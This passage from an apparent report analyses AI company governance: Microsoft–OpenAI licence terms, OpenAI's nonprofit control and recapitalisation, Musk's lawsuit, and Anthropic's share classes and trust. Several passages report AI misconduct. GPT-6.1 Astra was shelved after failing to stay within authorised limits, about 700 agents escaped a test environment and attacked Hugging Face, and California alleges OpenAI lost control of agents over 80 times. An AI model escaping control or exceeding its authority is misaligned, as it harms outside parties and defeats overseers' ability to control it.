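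Analysts at Directions on Microsoft, where Foley writes, disagreed about who came out ahead. Wes Miller thought the amendment should help distract regulators worried about Microsoft locking in customers, and that both companies were acknowledging they no longer had a clear lead. David Berry thought Microsoft had the easier position, because it can now offer whichever models are best, while OpenAI has to build the best models to attract cloud providers.

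Microsoft also remains heavily exposed to OpenAI as a customer. Early in 2026, OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $280 billion. If OpenAI could not pay for the computing power it had ordered, Microsoft would lose far more than it had invested in the company.

### Microsoft's filings and OpenAI's prospectus

Microsoft must report its dealings with OpenAI to investors, so its filings are the firmest public evidence of what the partnership is worth to the company. They give much less detail on IP. According to the annual report, Microsoft holds rights to OpenAI's IP, "including models and infrastructure", for use in its own products. This is consistent with the October statement, under which Microsoft kept its rights to IP on data-centre hardware and software.

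Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share, was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, about 7 percent of its total revenue. It had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised to invest. In the three months to September, its revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion. Bishop (2026) notes in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices.

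Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) notes that Microsoft does not disclose how much of this $10 billion is revenue share and how much is payment for cloud services. Neither company has publicly confirmed the 20 percent figure. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* cites reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, so a 20 percent share would be roughly $2 billion a quarter. Even if OpenAI earned twice as much, cloud services would account for more than half of the $10 billion.

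Microsoft's stake has shrunk as OpenAI has raised money from others. It was roughly 27 percent in October 2025, when the companies valued it at about $135 billion. It fell to about 25 percent in June 2026 and 24 percent in September.

OpenAI may soon have to publish more about the agreements. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public, but had not decided on timing. The prospectus was still confidential at the start of October, and SmartAsset relays a Financial Times report that Altman thought a listing unlikely before 2027. US rules generally require a company that goes public to file its most important contracts, though it may black out some sensitive terms.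 A public prospectus could therefore show what the licence covers after 2032 and whether the compute thresholds still exist. The companies appear not to have changed the terms again since April, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'OpenAI Is Going To Eat Microsoft Alive' Remark Returns* still described the April amendment as the basis of the partnership in mid-November.

### GPT-6 Astra under four sets of terms

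OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and people disagreed about whether it was AGI. Expansión's article *AGI has arrived* (2026) also reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus disputed the claim. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of interactive puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard test software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. The foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI.

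OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The table shows what Microsoft would hold if each set of terms had been in force that autumn. Every entry about a model is an inference from the published terms, and the weaker inferences are marked.

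| Terms | GPT-6 Astra, if nobody declares AGI | GPT-6 Astra, if OpenAI's board declares it AGI | GPT-6.1 Astra, unreleased | Evidence for the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A licence, if OpenAI chooses to grant one (inference) | Nothing (inference) | Nothing, unless OpenAI chooses to license it (inference) | Company statements, court exhibit |
| 2023 | An exclusive licence (inference) | No access to Astra, but continued rights to earlier models (inference) | Possibly a licence (weak inference) | Regulator's report, press reports |
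| October 2025 | An exclusive licence through 2032 (inference) | The same until the panel verifies AGI, then a non-exclusive licence with guardrails (inference) | A licence through 2032, or research rights that end sooner (weak inference) | Joint statement |
| April 2026 | A non-exclusive licence through 2032 (inference) | The same (inference) | Probably nothing until OpenAI releases it (weak inference) | Joint statement, press reports |

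Under the 2023 terms, Microsoft could have lost the newest model behind its products if OpenAI had declared AGI. The companies could have gone to court, where OpenAI would have cited the ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9 percent and Microsoft the score of 62.7 percent. Neither score measures whether Astra can do most economically valuable work, so they would have been little help to a judge.

The October terms would have given OpenAI a different reason to call Astra AGI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) announced that businesses could use the model through both Azure and Amazon's cloud. Before April 2026, OpenAI could have sold API access through Amazon only after AGI, except to national security customers. The panel's decision would in effect have determined whether Amazon could sell OpenAI's best model, and OpenAI and Microsoft would have known this when they argued their cases. The April terms let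 OpenAI sell Astra on any cloud, so it no longer has this reason to call the model AGI.

GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify because the October definition of research IP depends on how OpenAI intends to use a model. OpenAI built this one to sell, then decided not to sell it. If the original intention counts, GPT-6.1 is an ordinary model and Microsoft would have had rights to its weights through 2032. If the current plan counts, it is an internal model, and Microsoft's rights to it would have ended when its rights to the rest of the research IP did. Under the April terms, OpenAI could also argue that Microsoft does not need an unreleased model to commercialise anything. Microsoft could reply that its licence covers "models and products", including finished models that OpenAI does not sell.

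Nothing public indicates that Microsoft has a copy of GPT-6.1 or wants to release it. But if its licence covers the model, OpenAI's decision to shelve it would not necessarily bind Microsoft. The safety guardrails might not prevent a release either, because the October statement applied them only to models made after AGI, and a model can be too unreliable to release without being AGI.

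## Nonprofit control of OpenAI, 2015 to 2026

A nonprofit appoints the directors of OpenAI, the company that signed the licence with Microsoft. The nonprofit can replace them if they concede too much to a commercial partner, and one of its committees can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Nonprofit control faced its hardest test so far in November 2023, when the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive and took him back within five days.

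### Why OpenAI had a nonprofit parent

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They argued in their announcement that researchers free from financial obligations could focus better on "a positive human impact". No investor could press OpenAI to sell a system its directors considered dangerous, but it also had little to offer investors. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million in donations.

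In 2017 the founders discussed setting up a for-profit company and fell out over who would control it. In an email that later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit, Brockman and Sutskever warned him that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk left the board in early 2018.

The nonprofit's board governed the for-profit arm that OpenAI added in 2019. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the new company, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. These rules kept investors' money from directly influencing the board, but they did not cover employees, who received stakes in the for-profit arm and grew richer as its value rose.

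### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman, who chaired the board, and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. In a statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. Microsoft heard the news just before the public did.

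Brockman resigned the same day, and the board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Early on Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who by then regretted the dismissal, signed it too.

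Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while regulators were examining the partnership.

No law required the directors to back down. Neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote, and no court had questioned the dismissal. If the directors had refused, they would have kept control of a company that owned its models but had almost nobody left to work on them.

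### What Microsoft could offer the staff

That Monday, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft had all the IP rights and capability it would need if OpenAI disappeared. "We are below them, above them, around them," he said. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models in its data centres and sold them to customers through its products.

The IP rights, the computers and the job offers would each have had much less effect alone. Without a licence to OpenAI's IP, Microsoft could have hired its researchers, but they would have had to start again, and OpenAI could have sued over any trade secrets they brought. Without the computers, the researchers could not have trained a new model. Without an employer ready to take everyone at once, the staff would probably have gone to different competitors, which would have made their threat to leave together much less convincing.

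Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, but Salesforce had neither Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models nor its computing power. In their letter, the employees named Microsoft as their destination.

Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, and according to the source Wired later quoted, Microsoft could not use OpenAI's IP to pursue AGI. The board's one possible answer to Microsoft was to argue that a laboratory led by Altman and staffed by his former colleagues would be using the IP for that purpose. But a lawsuit would have taken months or years, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for the computers that kept ChatGPT running.

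Nadella testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's IP but not control of the company. He also testified that he had vetoed proposed directors during the talks about a new board. Microsoft had no vote on the board, so this veto presumably rested on its bargaining position. A partner that can turn down directors has some control over who governs the company, even if it cannot choose them. Nadella's two statements are easier to reconcile on the scale the CMA used in 2025, which has a level for material influence without control.

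Besides Microsoft's position, pressure from employees probably helped persuade the board to give way. Altman's dismissal put at risk a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many employees also admired Altman, and the board never gave them a detailed reason for removing him. A law firm that later reviewed the events for the new board concluded that a breakdown of trust, rather than concerns about product safety, had led to the dismissal. The board might have kept more of its staff if it had published evidence of a specific danger.

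The episode therefore suggests that legal control over a company is worth little if the staff can leave and continue the same work elsewhere. Microsoft's licence made this possible, so the nonprofit had weakened its own position years earlier by letting the company sign it. The episode is weak evidence that a commercial partner can overrule a nonprofit whenever it likes.

### How the 2025 recapitalisation changed the structure

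New investors wanted a more conventional company, and those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and leaving the nonprofit to run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, points out that the company's directors would at best have had to balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

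OpenAI dropped part of this plan in May 2025, saying the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had the power to challenge the deal because they supervise charities. After negotiating with both, OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC.

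The Foundation holds an ordinary stake in the company, which entitles it to a portion of the company's value, and a special class of shares, called Class N, which lets it appoint the company's directors. New investors reduce the Foundation's ordinary stake but not its power to appoint directors, so it could own 5 percent of the company and still choose the whole board.

OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the nonprofit's ordinary stake as 26 percent at closing, worth about $130 billion. The other stakes have since changed hands or shrunk. OpenAI completed a funding round on 31 March 2026, raising $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* reports that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and the chip maker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank $30 billion each.

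| Holder | October 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26 percent | About 23 percent in September (estimate) |
| Microsoft | About 27 percent | About 25 percent in June, 24 percent in September |
| Amazon | None | About 2 percent for its first $15 billion, or 6 percent if it invests the full $50 billion (arithmetic) |
| Employees and other investors | About 47 percent | Roughly half |

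The estimate for the Foundation assumes that new shares diluted its stake at the same rate as Microsoft's. It is consistent with the "close to $200 billion" that Not For Private Gain (2026) gave for the Foundation's holding in September, which would be 23 or 24 percent of $852 billion.

Sources value the Foundation's holding differently because they use different dates and count different things. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) summarises a tax filing, obtained by The New York Times, that put the holding at $167 billion on 31 December 2025. This included $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. The nonprofit started that year with about $14 million on hand.

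The rights to further shares are presumably the warrant OpenAI gave the Foundation. The Foundation will receive additional shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The share price at closing valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, so the company would need to be worth more than $5 trillion by 2040.

### Whether the nonprofit sold too cheaply

In the recapitalisation, the nonprofit gave up its right to everything above the caps on investors' returns in exchange for its stake and the warrant. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with over half of the shares, because it was selling its right to the enormous profits that would follow if AGI went well.

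Suppose, as an invented example, that the old caps limited investors to $500 billion in total. If OpenAI were worth $400 billion, the nonprofit might have received nothing under the caps, while a 26 percent stake would be worth $104 billion. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4.5 trillion under the caps but only $1.3 trillion from its stake, before any shares from the warrant.

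The Foundation gave up most of what it would have gained if OpenAI succeeded spectacularly. In return, it gets a large sum if OpenAI's success is more modest, and it can spend money sooner. The trade is sensible for an ordinary charity but much less so for a nonprofit meant to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, because the returns it gave up are the ones AGI would produce. OpenAI could reply that it might not have raised enough money to build AGI with the caps on investors' returns still in place, and nobody can show what investors would have accepted.

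The attorneys general kept the option of revisiting the question. California's promise not to object depended on the deal being fair or reasonable to the nonprofit "from a financial point of view", and on OpenAI having supplied accurate information.

### The attorneys general's conditions

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions that OpenAI accepted in California. Delaware issued a separate statement. A clause-by-clause comparison by Not For Private Gain shows that the two closely match, although only California's requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists that commitment among Rob Bonta's achievements, along with concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets.

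Under the memorandum, the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It also has the power to remove them, but the memorandum doesn't describe that power as sole, so someone else may have it too. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, or create other shares that can vote in director elections.

It is less clear whether the company needs the Foundation's approval for a new deal with a commercial partner, because a licence is not a sale and the memorandum does not mention Microsoft. The company does need approval for a "Deemed Liquidation Event", which start-up charters often define to include an exclusive licence of substantially all the company's assets. If OpenAI's charter uses that definition, a deal on the scale of Microsoft's old exclusive licence might need approval, but a non-exclusive licence to the same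 models would not.

The most important condition is that on "safety and security issues", OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, without balancing it against shareholders' returns or any other interest as they normally would. If Microsoft and Amazon had told customers that a new model would arrive in March, and testers found in February that it helped people attack power grids, the directors could not weigh the lost sales or the partners' anger against the danger.

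The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee enforces this from outside the company. The company must give it an effective right of approval over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, sits on the Foundation's board. He is not on the company's board but may attend its meetings as an observer.

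These powers have three gaps when a partner is involved. First, OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as a safety or security issue. A plan to send Microsoft a model's weights is both a commercial and a security matter, because each extra copy could be stolen. If the directors classify it as commercial, they may consider the revenue. Second, the committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model but has no authority over Microsoft, so its power over a model that Microsoft already holds depends on the licence. Third, a partner can put pressure on OpenAI without asking it to do anything unsafe, for example by charging more for computing power.

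The memorandum also requires the company to give the Foundation, without charge, the staff, technology and IP that it reasonably needs for its mission, which is an unusual right for a shareholder. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The right is less than ownership, because any access must preserve the value of the IP. But the Foundation could use it to have the company's engineers examine a model for the committee.

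The Foundation's board can still give up its Class N shares and, with them, its control. It must give the California attorney general 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change that materially reduces the shares' rights. The attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the proposed change, but he cannot veto it and would have to go to court to stop it.

### Musk's lawsuit

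Musk, by contrast, argued that OpenAI should never have handed so much to investors. In a federal lawsuit filed in August 2024, he claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by building a business with money he had donated to a nonprofit. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped them break the trust.

Musk wanted the defendants to give up their gains. An expert he hired estimated these at up to $134 billion for OpenAI and Microsoft together. Before the trial, Musk asked for any award to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the company's conversion.

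The first phase of the trial ended on 18 May 2026, when nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought his trust and unjust enrichment claims too late. Under the verdict form, they had to stop there, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the case. They therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped. The jury was only advisory because the claims were for a judge to decide, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict two days later.

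OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk knew about the plans for a for-profit arm long before he sued, and the 2018 term sheet supported their argument. The verdict is good evidence that Musk waited too long, but it does not establish that OpenAI's conversion was lawful. It also doesn't bind the attorneys general, and California law generally gives its attorney general ten years to bring a claim over a charitable trust.

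Musk said he would appeal. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, because parties usually cannot appeal until the whole case is over. As of 10 August, according to a review by Mondaq, she had not granted the request and he had not filed a notice of appeal.

In the second phase, Musk and his AI company, xAI, claim that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals through exclusive licensing, exclusive supply of computing power and limits on OpenAI's investors funding competitors. The judge expressed doubts about these claims in June, citing "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for more argument before ruling. Microsoft had already given up its exclusive licence in April, so an order to end it would now achieve nothing, though Musk could still claim damages for earlier years.

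OpenAI has counterclaims against Musk for unfair competition and interference with its business. In July the judge appointed R. David Proctor as mediator to try to settle the entire dispute. If mediation fails, he may help the court manage the competition claims.

Kolter testified at the trial that his committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He reported no resistance from the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This seems to conflict with the memorandum, which puts the safety committee in the nonprofit.

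### Is the control only formal?

Critics argue that the Foundation cannot supervise a company that its own directors run. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the new structure, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who, like Kolter, serves only the Foundation. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

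If the company's directors approved a risky deal with Microsoft, the Foundation would have to rely on nine people who had just voted on the deal to object to it. Kolter and Christiano could warn the public or the attorneys general, but they could not outvote the others. The mission-only rule reduces this conflict on safety questions, since directors should consider only the mission on both boards, but it does little on financial questions.

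Some directors also have ties to companies that do business with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* counts Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo among the shareholders of the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that is an OpenAI business partner. Not For Private Gain notes that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. These ties do not prove that any director put a private interest first. But the 2019 rules would have stopped directors with a stake in the for-profit arm from voting on conflicts between investors and the mission, and nobody has announced an equivalent rule for directors with ties to customers or suppliers.

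The Foundation also depends on the company for information. Kolter's committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had any dedicated staff. The Foundation has hired people to make grants, and it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. As of September 2026, it had no chief executive.

Critics found their strongest example in July 2026, when about 700 agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later. Not For Private Gain rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only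 rule.

It isn't known whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, the episode mainly shows that the committee lacked information and is weak evidence about its willingness to act. A right to halt releases is also a poor safeguard against this kind of accident, because the harm came from a test of a model OpenAI had not released.

On 16 November 2026, California sued the Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state sued under its unfair business practices and public nuisance laws, which apply to any company, rather than under the memorandum. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered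 the public* (2026) reports Bonta's view that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

The memorandum gave Bonta's office quarterly meetings with the company's senior staff and a promise of timely information, but in his complaint he accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. If this is accurate, a regulator with a signed agreement and legal powers struggled to learn what had happened, and part-time directors might find it even harder. No court has ruled on these allegations.

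OpenAI rejects the charge that it has sidelined the nonprofit. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control" and now has a direct route to major resources before AGI arrives. OpenAI says the overlapping boards help it avoid "fragmented governance" and advance the mission and commercial success together. A spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit by California Attorney General Rob Bonta appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with his office.

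OpenAI's case for overlapping boards is stronger than critics allow. In 2023, a board with several outsiders dismissed Altman with little understanding of how staff and investors would react. Directors who know the company well might make fewer such mistakes and might notice a bad contract earlier. But they also share the company's assumptions, and outsiders lack the votes to correct them.

Kolter's two delays are the best evidence that the control is more than formal, because the committee used its power and the company complied. But their dates, length and cost to OpenAI are not public. A company has little reason to resist a short delay, so these two do not show whether the committee could hold back a model for a year against the wishes of Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI's own staff.

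### What a stock market listing might change

OpenAI has taken the first formal step towards a listing. According to The Straits Times, $35 billion of Amazon's promised $50 billion depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. A declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's access to new technology under its original terms, but it would bring OpenAI more money from Amazon. At least until the company lists, its board would therefore have a financial reason to declare a model AGI even if it had doubts.

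The Foundation could keep its control after a listing, because ordinary shares need not carry a vote on directors. Google's founders similarly kept control through special shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a listing. A prospectus would normally have to describe both, so terms that are now secret would become public.

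A listing would also give many more shareholders the right to sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders of an unlisted public benefit corporation can ask a court to enforce its duty to balance profit against its purpose only if together they hold at least 2 percent of the shares. At a valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion. Once the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. Shareholders could use this right to argue that OpenAI had given too little weight to either profit or its mission. The public, for whose benefit the Foundation exists, would not have this right unless they bought shares.

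The effect on employees may matter more. In 2023 staff could sell shares only in occasional deals that the company arranged, and a threat to one such deal added to their anger. After a listing, they would see their savings fall within minutes of an unpopular decision. If the safety committee blocked an important model, the directors would have to defend the decision to thousands of employees who were losing money and could find work at several companies with enough computers to train a competing model.

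## Anthropic, its trust and its cloud investors

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at $81.3 billion, a record for a first share sale. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that the shares closed their first day at just over $97.

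Anthropic's new shareholders and its largest commercial partners have very little say in how the company is run. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), but their shares carry almost no votes. Amazon and Google influence Anthropic mainly through the computers they supply.

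### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, describes five classes of shares. Only two entitle the holder to a portion of the company's value.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and earlier investors | One per share, capped at 49.9 percent of ordinary votes in total | Yes |
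| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own (Founder LLC) | 50.1 percent of ordinary votes | None |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

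The founders' 50.1 percent of the vote stays fixed however many Class A shares Anthropic issues, because Class A holders always divide the other 49.9 percent. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder also has 1.6 percent of the total vote through Class A shares. The seven founders therefore control about 61 percent of ordinary votes if they agree, though they own only about 13 percent of the stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which would not reduce their power over the Class F vote.

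International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* reported that Anthropic would have about 13.1 billion shares after its IPO. Each founder's roughly 240 million shares make up 3.2 percent of Class A, which implies about 7.5 billion Class A shares. Most of the rest must be Class N, so roughly two-fifths of Anthropic's stock has no ordinary vote.

If Amazon sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they become Class A shares and the buyer can vote them, but Amazon can't gain votes this way. Delaware law would still usually give Amazon's class of shareholders its own vote on charter changes that would specifically harm that class. Amazon and Google should also be able to sue if the directors fail to balance profit against Anthropic's stated purpose, since the right to bring such a suit depends on owning shares rather than voting them.

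Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The OpenAI Foundation has both a large stake and the power to appoint directors. Anthropic's fund has no votes, and power over the board belongs to a separate trust with no financial stake.

### Who wins a disagreement

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that could earn billions of dollars, and the trustees want to delay its release until testers know more. The trustees cannot order the company to wait. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust has power only through the directors it elects and cannot itself dismiss the chief executive.

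The board has seven seats, and the trust fills four. If those four directors agree, they can outvote the other three, delay a model and, if necessary, replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei. However, each director owes duties to the company and may disagree with the trustees, who would then have to remove that director and find another.

The trust also has to fill its seats to control the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described the board as it stood on 7 October 2026, before the share sale. One of the four board seats that the trust fills had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The trust had elected three of the six remaining directors, and the others were Amodei, his sister Daniela and an investors' representative. Under the charter then in force, Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of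 interest. The trust could therefore have lost a vote on delaying a model, even though it had the right to choose a majority of the board.

If the founders opposed the delay, they could use the Class F share to replace the three directors whom the trust does not choose. That would not change the outcome, because only the trust can remove its four directors.

The founders have a stronger option if the staff support them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus in his newsletter thezvi, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote through Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes have therefore given up the profit on much of their stock, but they may still have plenty left and may trust the founders more than the trustees.

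Outside shareholders can't force or block an early release. If every public shareholder voted for one and the founders voted against it, the founders would win. Amazon and Google would have no vote, but because they supply Anthropic with computing, they could call Amodei and expect him to answer.

Public shareholders matter most when the founders are divided. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, reports that any four of them can decide how to use the Class F share. If three want to approve a proposal, three want to reject it and one abstains, the share follows the Class A vote, so a 60–40 split among Class A holders would become a 60–40 result overall. The founders would still have some influence, because they own about 22 percent of Class A.

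### When the founders' share ends

The Class F share has no expiry date, but it ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. The employees' Class E shares end with it. All seven founders are still at the company, so this is probably many years away.

The trust would then be the strongest body in the company. It would still elect most of the board, and the founders could not outvote Class A holders in choosing the other directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a republished Reuters report, adds that the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms. To replace their directors, shareholders would have to win elections over several years. Amazon and Google would still have no ordinary votes.

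Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its Class T share. The company's charter would still require directors to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose, whoever held the share, but this is a weaker safeguard than a trust that can dismiss them.

### How the trust has changed since 2023

The trust looked quite different in its first public description. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. They would also get advance notice of certain important decisions.

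According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a discussion of the company's charter, the trust's full powers would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised far more than that, so the trust did not have to wait until 2027. The board later grew to seven seats and the trust's share to four.

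The founders' share is the larger change. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of the prospectus and finds no Class F share in the first, which left control with the trust. Lawyers added the founders' 50.1 percent in a later draft, apparently because of outside investors. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people who said that extra votes would help insulate the founders from shareholder pressure. The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

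Without Class F, public shareholders would have elected the three remaining directors and decided most shareholder proposals. A hostile fund could not have won a majority of the board, but it could have elected some of its own candidates. The founders have prevented this and gained a permanent role alongside a trust that was supposed to be the main check on them.

### Critics of the trust, and Anthropic's answers

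*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the earliest serious criticism of the trust. It argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. Its writer later welcomed news that the trust's number of seats was rising on schedule, but remained worried about investors' power over it.

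Anthropic itself had disclosed in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It called the arrangement an experiment and said the required majority would grow as the trust gained power. This is a reasonable precaution for an untested body, since trustees who choose their own successors might make bad decisions for decades with nobody able to stop them. But outsiders could not judge how strong the trust was without knowing how large the majority had to be and who counted towards it.

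If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, founders and employees can now overrule the trust, but business partners such as Amazon and Google cannot. That would partly answer the original criticism, because the people who can overrule the trust now work at Anthropic and have mostly promised their shares to charity. It would also raise a new criticism, because the trust exists partly to restrain the company's leaders, who would need only their own staff's support to overrule it. In 2023, OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board.

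Critics also object to secrecy. As of early October 2026, according to loops, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement to which the trust appeared to be a party. The voting agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in a certain way. OpenAI's comparable promises to California are in a public memorandum.

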